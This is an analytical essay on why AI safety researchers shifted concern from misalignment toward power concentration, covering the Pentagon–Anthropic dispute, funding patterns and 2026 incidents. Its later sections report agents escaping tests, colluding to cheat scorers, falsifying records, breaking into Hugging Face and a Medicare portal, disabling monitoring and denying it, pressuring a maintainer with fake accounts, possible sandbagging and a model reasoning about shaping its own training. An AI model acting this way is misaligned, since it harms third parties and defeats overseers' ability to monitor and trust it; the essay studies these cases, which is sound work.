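In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and in June its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new names could mean that both governments wanted to distance themselves from the word "safety", but they aren't evidence that any danger had become more or less likely. Despite its new name, the British institute kept studying whether models might escape human control.

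The new names could still have influenced researchers. Someone who wants to work with a government institute has a reason to describe a test for hidden goals as security research. If this was the main effect, the wording of papers would have changed after early 2025, but the experiments would have stayed much the same.

This kind of pressure explains a move towards misuse much better than a move towards concentrated power. Security officials already work to stop terrorists and foreign hackers, but they have less reason to welcome research on how their own government might stage a coup. The summit polls suggest that safety leaders' concern had shifted more towards concentrated power, so a wish to please governments can't explain much of that shift.

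### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the American government and Anthropic fought openly over who should decide how the military uses AI. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the dispute began when the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's terms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. Officials then had up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon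 within hours of the government's first move against Anthropic.

The government had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to fight in two courts, which first split in April. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that an appeals court in Washington had declined to suspend one designation while a judge in California was still blocking a broader government ban.

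In August the California judge, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic. According to Michigan Public, she found that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it, and had no real basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model. On 25 September the Washington court ruled for the government by two votes to one.

These rulings conflict less than they seem to. According to Bot Mutiny, the Washington majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law, but was applying a broader one from 2018. The majority held that this law covers any supplier who could manipulate a product to deny the military a function, whatever the supplier's motives. Anthropic said it had no remote off switch. The judges replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the military can't keep using old versions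 forever.

The courts disagreed about free speech. Lin thought the government had punished Anthropic for its opinions, while the Washington majority thought it had excluded the company only for refusing a contract term. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the 2018 law was aimed at sabotage and deception, not at a contractor that openly enforces limits on its product. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the government's demands or be branded a threat.

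Davidson and colleagues had hoped that some safeguards would survive a power-hungry leader because a government can't rewrite its contract with an AI company by itself. The dispute only partly supports that hope. Hegseth could not make Anthropic drop its limits, but he could penalise the company and turn to a competitor, so any remaining protection depends on the competitor's terms.

The dispute may also have changed the risk itself. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. If other companies believe this, they will be less likely to refuse. But the ruling may not last. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to rehear the case, because it had reversed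 panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

None of this shows that officials were planning anything illegal. They asked for lawful uses, and they had a serious worry of their own. According to Bot Mutiny, an Anthropic executive had questioned how a contractor used Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and a senior official feared that the company might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Still, a private company with a veto over military operations would also have a great deal of unchecked power. The dispute adds to the reasons to worry about who controls AI, but it doesn't settle whether the company or the state is the greater concern.

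The dispute also produced months of headlines, which are easy to overcount as evidence. If such a dispute is twice as likely under a government inclined to abuse AI as under one that isn't, someone who started at even odds should put the chance of that inclination at 67%. If they instead count the ultimatum, the designation, the two rulings and the appeal as five independent pieces of evidence, each that strong, they will reach 97%.

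The dispute cannot have started the shift, because Forethought and 80,000 Hours had published their main work on concentrated power in 2025. But it may have influenced the summit surveys, since the organisers collected the answers in the same month as Hegseth's ultimatum.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, four days after the Washington ruling, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Anthropic joined the White House meeting, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The accord was voluntary, though the White House was considering giving it legal force.

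The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety and supported building data centres quickly. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

One could reasonably infer that the government accepted the need for some outside checks on AI companies but did not want to slow them down. Independent audits might catch a secret loyalty if auditors can examine the training data. A board created by the president is a less convincing check on the president. An arrangement between the government and a few leading companies also looks a little like the council in the 80,000 Hours scenario, although a voluntary accord gives neither side much new power over the other. The accord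 came too late to explain any change of mind before the autumn of 2026.

### Where the money went

If researchers had simply followed the money, most would have stayed with misalignment. The largest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives these totals:

| Year | AI safety, security and building the field | Biosecurity |
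|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Over $150 million so far |

Coefficient Giving's biosecurity budget covers some dangers unrelated to AI, but in a 2026 call for proposals the funder named viruses engineered with AI tools among the biggest risks. Its biosecurity and AI safety budgets both roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025, so it was not cutting AI safety to pay for work on biological misuse.

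Coefficient Giving said it was speeding up its grantmaking because transformative AI might arrive within a few years, and because it wanted organisations to be ready for a possible wave of new donations. It did not present the increase as a judgment about which AI danger was worst. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. Redwood Research was due to receive more than $70 million over two years.

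Calls for proposals give a better idea of what funders wanted researchers to work on. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) asked for technical work and singled out the risk that AI systems might pursue goals nobody gave them. Granted AI, a directory of grants, put the budget at about $40 million. A broader call on AI governance, listed under *Request for Proposals*, invited work on policy, law and international coordination.

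Two other funders asked specifically about concentrated power, in Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* and Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*. Longview advises wealthy donors on where to give. The calls came in this order:

| Funder | Subject | Date | Money on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Concentrated power | Last review from October 2024 | Up to $4 million in total |
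| Open Philanthropy | Technical AI safety | 2025 | About $40 million in total |
| Coefficient Giving | AI governance | Closed January 2026 | Usually $200,000 to $2 million a year per grant |
| Coefficient Giving | Biosecurity | Closed May 2026 | Part of a budget of over $100 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | Concentrated power | Closed July 2026 | Usually $100,000 to $2 million a year per grant |

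### Whether the money came first

In 2024, before Forethought published *AI-Enabled Coups*, the Future of Life Institute offered money for work on concentrated power. This was probably the $4 million programme that 80,000 Hours counted in 2025. But most of the 13 projects it chose were not about coups. They included journalism about AI companies' political influence, advice on competition law, and a way to pay news organisations and others whose data trains AI. The institute used "power concentration" broadly enough to cover corporate monopolies, and even mentioned a future in which uncontrolled AI left no human in charge.

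By contrast, Longview Philanthropy called for proposals specifically on extreme power concentration. It listed nearly the same routes to power that Davidson and colleagues had set out a year earlier, so in this case the ideas came before the call.

The dates therefore count against the theory that large public grants created the interest in AI-enabled coups. They don't rule out a subtler influence, because donors can encourage research privately long before they announce a programme, and researchers can guess what donors will like. Money may matter much more from 2026 onwards. Longview Philanthropy offered to pay for training and career changes because too few people worked on the problem, so any later growth in the field will partly reflect that offer.

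Money also came from foundations outside AI safety. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded. According to the Taipei Times (2023), Gebru was already warning about wealth concentrating in a few corporations and wanted the debate to move away from extinction. Some safety researchers later came to share their critics' concern about corporate power.

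In his reply to Hutchinson, MacAskill estimated that AI safety still received 10 to 100 times as many resources as work on AI-enabled concentration of human power, though he put a question mark after the figure. The estimate covered money and labour, adjusted for quality, among effective altruists and the AI safety community.

The published figures make this plausible. If Longview made twenty grants of $1 million a year, for example, they would total a fiftieth of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI in 2026. The true ratio is hard to estimate because some work, such as audits for hidden goals, helps with both problems.

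MacAskill saw part of the shift as a correction to this imbalance. If every doubling of resources brings the same amount of progress on either problem, giving misalignment fifty times the resources is right only if progress on it is fifty times as valuable. Few people who take both dangers seriously would believe that. But a new field may not have enough good projects to use a sudden increase in funding, so this argument supports steady growth better than an immediate move to equal funding.

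### Who gains from which fear

Some critics have long suspected the motives behind AI safety. In 2023 they were suspicious of the concern about extinction, and the writer Émile Torres told the Taipei Times that profit motivated much of that debate. A sceptic now might instead suspect the motives behind the concern about misuse and concentrated power. In a review of 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) found little discussion of the power of large technology companies, and described critics who saw talk of uncontrollable AI as a political manoeuvre. Their September 2024 search used terms such as "human extinction" and "rogue AI", which would tend to find papers about misalignment, and much of the debate took place outside academic journals.

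If AI companies benefit from talk of both extinction and misuse, their interests can't explain why people moved from one concern to the other. To explain the shift by incentives, we would need to know which companies gain from which fear.

A company that sells access to models on its own servers has a clear interest in warning about misuse. The danger that terrorists could use its models gives it a responsible-sounding reason to keep its weights private and screen its customers, which also protects its business. Fear of China builds support for export controls that hold back its competitors. A company that gives its weights away has nearly the opposite interest, and would benefit more from warning that closed companies could gain too much power.

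AI companies gain little from warnings that the head of an AI company could stage a coup. Statements or actions that hurt a company's interests are better evidence of what its leaders believe than ones that help it. Anthropic lost military business when it refused the Pentagon's demands in February 2026, although the refusal may also have won over customers who disliked those demands.

Campaigners have a different motive for focusing on misuse and concentrated power, which politicians may find easier to understand than misaligned AI. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Alfour (2026) recalled that some people had advised his organisation, ControlAI, to focus on "current issues". This is direct evidence of the pressure Hutchinson described.

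Alfour thought the advice was wrong. In little more than a year, ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 supported its campaign on extinction, superintelligence and binding regulation. Politicians risk very little by supporting a campaign, and this was only one country. But it shows that campaigners could talk openly about extinction and lawmakers would still listen. Those who avoided the subject to win over politicians may not have needed to.

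Alignment researchers have reasons to keep presenting alignment as a large problem. Their skills and jobs depend on it, and an organisation with $160 million for alignment research would find it awkward to announce that the problem was nearly solved. But incentives can't explain why Garriga-Alonso gave up his job, or why Leike and Hubinger disagreed while working for the same company.

Researchers on concentrated power have similar incentives in the other direction. A newcomer can become a leading expert more easily in a field of a few dozen people than in one of many hundreds, and donors have begun to fund people who move into the field. Effective altruists may also want a new mission. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* notes that some people thought the movement was fading, and proposes expanding its work to include concentrated power, AI welfare and other neglected subjects. But the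 movement has always looked for neglected problems, so the proposal could equally follow from its usual method.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Most of these explanations make different predictions about who would have moved, and when:

| If the main cause was... | One would expect... |
|---|---|
| Better results in alignment | People who followed the results closely to move first |
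| Real weakness in American checks and balances | People of different political views to move, and concern to fall if the courts and Congress grew stronger |
| Political polarisation | The government's opponents to move most, and their concern to fall when it left office, even without new safeguards |
| A wish to persuade politicians | Public statements to move further than private estimates |
| Company interests | Employees' views to depend on how their company makes money |
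| Donors' preferences | People who rely on grants to move more than people with secure jobs, and to do so after learning what donors want |
| Deference | Many people to hold the new view without being able to explain or defend it |

Existing evidence covers only a few rows. The summit polls are a weak test of whether researchers were just choosing a better message for politicians. Attendees answering questions about their own field's priorities still wanted more work on human takeover. But at least one respondent was thinking partly about persuasion, and others may have been too.

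Funders could provide a much better test of their own influence by publishing the subjects and dates of all applications they received, including rejected ones. Anyone could then check whether proposals on concentrated power increased before or after donors showed interest. Grant totals can't show this, because they include only what donors chose to fund.

Researchers could also question the same people before and after a political event. For example, if the full Washington court overturned the ruling against Anthropic, people who had worried because the courts seemed unable to restrain the government should become somewhat less concerned. People who had simply adopted the prevailing view would have less reason to change their minds.

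Evidence that newer models are harder to control would be an even better test. People who began to focus on concentrated power because models had become easier to control should then return, at least partly, to worrying about alignment. Those whoChose that focus because it appealed to politicians or donors would have little reason to change unless the politicians and donors changed their minds first.

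## Misaligned behaviour in 2026 and whether it reverses the shift

Many researchers began to worry more about the people directing AI because models mostly seemed to do what people asked. In the second half of 2026, AI companies and a government institute described AI agents that had broken into computers, cheated and lied. (Agents are AI systems that work through tasks on their own, using tools such as a web browser.) How much these cases should change anyone's mind depends on why the agents behaved this way. An agent may be over-eager to finish its task, dishonest about its work, or pursuing a goal of its own, and sometimes more than one of these is true.

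### Bounded misalignment

In his July essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak claimed that current models show only "bounded misalignment", in which failures relate to the task. A model may solve a narrow version of its task that follows the letter of the instructions but not the spirit, or it may finish the task by ignoring limits that any user would obviously want. Barak thought that models generally do not pretend to work on one thing while covertly pursuing an unrelated long-term goal. He offered this as an impression, without a precise definition, and did not promise that it would stay true as models improved.

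If he is right, AI systems can monitor one another. A developer could tell one model to repair a program and another to report anything dangerous the first one does. The monitor may miss some dangerous actions, but it would not deliberately hide them, so adding more monitors improves the odds of catching them. If each monitor independently catches 80% of dangerous actions, three together catch 99.2%. Extra monitors would not help if they all colluded with the model they watch. Barak also said that a monitor need not be weaker than the model it watches, because a stronger model is no less trustworthy as long as its misalignment stays bounded.

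Barak's defence against concentrated power depends on the same claim. He did not want to rely on a model's good character to stop officials abusing their power, partly because a model in a classified setting knows too little about the outside world to recognise a power grab. He preferred to give strong AI to the people who oversee governments. Officials can't hide wrongdoing from an AI monitor by giving it too many documents to read, and its operators can erase its memory afterwards, so they could let it see more secrets than a human inspector. If models began to collude, both AI takeover and abuse of power by officials would become harder to prevent.

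The clearest refutation of the claim would be a model that deliberately sabotaged its work for reasons unrelated to that work, or a monitor that knowingly protected another model. Cheating on a hard test would not refute it, because Barak expects models to do that. Finding neither kind of refutation is only moderately reassuring, because a scheming model would try to hide. Barak therefore wanted developers to monitor models throughout training, when they might catch a schemer that was still bad at hiding.

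### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model and GPT-5.6 Sol could attack software. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research studied about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had used an improvised message board to help one another cheat. Of these, 700 joined the attack.

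The agents' written reasoning suggests that they were trying to pass the test. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI also found that 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were among the 198, out of 898 in the test, that no model had ever solved. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved. Agents that mainly wanted freedom or power would have had much less reason to misbehave more when their tasks were harder.

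This fits bounded misalignment, but "over-eager" makes the agents sound more helpful than they were. OpenAI wanted to know whether its models could find software flaws, but the agents pursued the score by stealing answers, which did not show whether they could. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded such cheating in training. For example, one agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original, copied it and received the reward. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave a similar explanation in September, arguing that when a scoring program fails to notice cheating, the cheating becomes more likely next time. Karnofsky had described much the same fault in 2016, in a hypothetical system that tampers with the sensor that reports its reward.

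An agent that pursues high scores also shows that Barak's claim is ambiguous. In one sense the agent has a goal of its own, because it pursues a high score whatever task it is given. But doing the task is usually how it gets the score, so its goal will nearly always look related to the task, and the difference will show only when cheating is easier.

The agents also tried to disguise their cheating. More than 7% of the transcripts contained deliberately false records, though the ones investigators saw were crude trials that were easy to notice. Most of this deception was aimed at the automatic scorer. Greenblatt reported that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and OpenAI also found little sign of it. This is somewhat reassuring, but it would be more so if humans did most of the checking.

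The agents' cooperation is the hardest part to reconcile with Barak's argument, which assumes that models with different instructions will not collude. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs so that others could learn about the scorer. Over-eagerness to finish their own tasks can hardly explain this. The incident shows that separate instructions are not enough to prevent collusion, but it doesn't show that monitors would collude. OpenAI thought the cooperation came from training agents to work in teams, and these agents faced the same kind of test, while a monitor and the model it watches have different jobs.

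OpenAI also provided the best evidence for Barak's practical conclusion. After the incident, it tested the AI reviewer it offers to customers on a sample of the transcripts and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. But the agents had not been trying to get past that reviewer, so it might do worse against agents that were.

### OpenAI's other cases

In September OpenAI began to publish cases of misconduct under a voluntary framework. It had published 19 by mid-October, most of them from May or June, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, described the first batch. These are some of the most informative cases from the two articles:

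| What the agent did | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Took 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had blocked it | Over-eager |
| Spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that nobody had given it, to finish a test | Over-eager |
| Invented earnings figures for a California county when it could not find them | Dishonest |
| Solved a problem, then uploaded a file so that it could cite a web source | Dishonest, to satisfy an instruction |
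| Left notes telling later agents to be "transparent only if asked" | Dishonest |
| Tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings while grading another model | Dishonest |
| Left notes telling itself not to be subservient to humans | Unclear, possibly a separate goal |

The agents that took the hospital data and spent the cryptocurrency both questioned whether they should, then talked themselves into it. One wrote that the money was "effectively abandoned". They had not simply misunderstood the limits, but clearer instructions may still help a great deal. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments after the Hugging Face incident, agents became more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure when OpenAI ran them with the instructions and software from its products.

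The notes about subservience are the hardest to reconcile with Barak's argument. A model wrote them 27 times while OpenAI was training a new version of Astra. In one, it wrote that it did not "answer to corporations or governments". It is hard to see how this would help with an ordinary task. But the note closely resembles the prompts people write to get chatbots to break their rules, and the model may have been imitating those. Researchers could find out by checking whether agents that read the notes then behaved differently across many unrelated tasks. Without that test, the notes are weak evidence of a lasting goal, though OpenAI was right to investigate them.

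The best-known break-in after Hugging Face was in Australia. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported that in June an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal for the country's public health insurance scheme and opened both public and non-public files. The government did not learn of it until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Health statistics would be a strange target for an AI seeking power, so the more likely explanation is that the agent was over-eager in looking something up, although the break-in alone can't prove it.

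ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases from October in which agents disabled monitoring. One agent switched off automatic alerts to the security team because it had earlier been told not to send messages during a search. The other was moving a program to a new system and removed its monitor to match a reference version, then told the user it had not done so. OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

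Over-persistence could explain why the agents removed the safeguards, but it explains the false denial less well. An agent that thought removing the monitor was part of the job had no obvious reason to deny doing it. It may have misreported its work by mistake, as models often do, but it had considered whether to keep the monitor, which makes dishonesty more likely. Neither case shows a plan to escape oversight, but both show that developers can lose their monitoring without one, because an agent may treat a safeguard as an obstacle to finishing its task.

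These reports don't reliably show which company's models behave worst. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection that scores overreach and deception separately, took 21 of its 24 public cases from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from OpenAI. That split probably reflects what the companies had chosen to publish by then more than how their models behaved.

### Why over-eagerness can still be dangerous

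In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Mowshowitz argued that the old fears about misalignment still apply, even if most of these agents were just too eager to finish their tasks. He thought that a model that breaks its restrictions to complete its task shows the most classic alignment failure of all. He was writing after OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model because of earlier incidents, and he praised OpenAI for the pause and for explaining it in detail.

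Mowshowitz is right about the history. Bostrom's AI with its 32 paperclips has no secret goal, and it takes resources only because they help it reach the goal it has. A separate goal makes an AI harder to monitor, but a disaster doesn't require one.

Barak accepted much of this. He wrote that even bounded misalignment could be extremely harmful where the stakes were high, and his main example was AI that helps to build the next AI. He expected misalignment to grow or shrink in that process rather than stay exactly level. If the rate of harmful actions rose by 10% with each generation, it would be nearly seven times as high after twenty generations, and if it fell by 10%, it would drop to about an eighth of its starting level. Barak was optimistic that developers could make it shrink with enough effort and without new discoveries.

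Misalignment and misuse also overlap. An agent that breaks into a government website while working for a researcher who never asked it to would presumably do the same for a criminal who did. The same behaviour counts as misalignment in the first case and as misuse in the second, where the agent is following instructions.

### The test of Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, had escaped a testing environment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. Both companies put much of the blame on small operational mistakes and on tasks so hard that the agents resorted to cheating.

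Britain's AISI described the most carefully studied case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). In a July test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI had given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards. According to AISI, no harm resulted.

AISI tested the most charitable explanation, that the model thought the project was part of the test, by replaying the scenario and telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often. When AISI asked it separately about such an attack, it often answered that the attack would be harmful. The model may not have believed what AISI told it about the target, but if it did, neither ignorance of the facts nor ignorance of right and wrong explains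 the attacks.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their outputs also more often included statements that AISI was testing them. The drop in attacks may therefore come partly from better behaviour and partly from better recognition of tests. Leike's 2025 audits had the same problem.

Anthropic, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The description is fair, because the fake accounts were meant to fool a person, whereas OpenAI's agents had mostly tried to fool a scoring program. But the deception seems to have served the hacking task, and there is little sign of any other goal. The AI was more likely dishonest because it was too eager to do what it was told. That is still a misuse risk, since it would have served an operator who wanted this attack well.

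### Reasoning about training in GLM-5.3

In October Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, published *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026). The paper reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions during training will shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted.

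This behaviour comes closest to pursuing a separate goal, because the goals of later models have nothing to do with the task at hand. It is not over-eagerness about a task or, on the face of it, dishonesty. But the separate goal seems loyal, because a model that protects what its developers want is trying to be intent aligned over a much longer period than anyone asked for.

Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. If the model is wrong about what its developers want, it might resist the training that would correct it. Hubinger had feared that a model would behave well in training to protect its goals, and GLM-5.3 shows that a model can come up with part of this strategy on its own. GLM-5.3 did so only occasionally, and for goals that seemed benign, so the finding is an early warning rather than evidence of scheming.

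### Whether monitors would notice

Bounded misalignment is reassuring only if developers can tell when it exceeds those bounds, and GPT-6 Astra made this harder. OpenAI called it the world's most intelligent and aligned model, and the publication Transformer acknowledged that extensive tests suggested it was better aligned than earlier models. But OpenAI also wrote that if Astra covertly sandbagged, deliberately doing worse than it could, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

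Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, was "very worried" that Astra was doing this on safety tasks it disliked. If he is right, Astra is already a counterexample to Barak's claim, because it would be pretending to do safety research while pursuing an aim of its own. But Williams was only expressing a worry, and a model can also do badly on a task because the task is hard.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra misbehaved less often than its predecessor but was better able to hide misbehaviour, a combination that *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* described as frightening. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* questioned whether the good results were strong evidence of alignment. In one test, OpenAI had placed answers that Astra could steal beside some of the hardest hacking problems. A model that recognised the trap would leave the answers alone whatever its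 goals were.

Good behaviour is weaker evidence against scheming when a model is better at hiding, although better hiding does not itself make scheming more likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is a schemer, and an honest model always passes a test. A pass lowers that chance to about 5% if a schemer would pass half the time, but only to about 9.5% if a schemer would pass 95% of the time. Someone who became optimistic because models kept passing tests should put less weight on Astra's results than on similar results from a model that was easier to read.

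### Few public changes of mind

Few researchers publicly changed their ranking of AI risks between August and December 2026. The most prominent statement came from OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, who said it was a good time to slow down and cited misaligned models that the company had not released, as Mowshowitz reported. That suggests greater concern about misalignment, but slowing down would also give governments more time to prepare for misuse, so it isn't clear which danger he ranked first. Dalrymple had moved the other way, lowering his estimate to under 5%, but he had done so by July, before most of these cases became public.

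One reason opinion has not shifted may be that both sides had expected something like this. Barak's and Hubinger's theories both predict that models will cheat and overreach, so the incidents should give anyone little reason to switch views. Each side could also find support in the details. Most agents stuck to their tasks, as Barak would expect, while some cooperated, concealed things and removed safeguards.

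The more surprising news was how poorly OpenAI had supervised its agents. In mid-October it added four cases, all from June, and it had not known about three of them until August or September. Mowshowitz described "total failures" of its infrastructure and supervision. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all its reinforcement learning and evaluations, which suggests that part of the problem was a lack of monitoring. This should raise anyone's estimate of the risk from misalignment, even if they think the technical problem is easy, because a solution helps only if developers use it.

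Poor supervision also adds to the case for worrying about concentrated power. If a company can overlook hundreds of agents working together, it might also overlook a secret loyalty ordered by one of its leaders. Outsiders mostly depend on what the company publishes. Suppose someone had put the chance of AI takeover at 5% and human takeover at 8%. If the incidents doubled the first figure to 10%, misalignment would become their top concern again, unless the same incidents also raised the chance of human takeover to, say, 12%.

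The response to misaligned agents could also increase the danger from people. Barak guessed that if AI went badly, the cause would probably be a "hot mess" of several problems. In his example, terrorists use AI in an attack, and the American government panics and keeps all new models from the public, so only the companies and the security services can use the best AI. Rumours about its power spread after one or two unreleased models act in the outside world without authorisation. China starts its own secret programme, and eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first.
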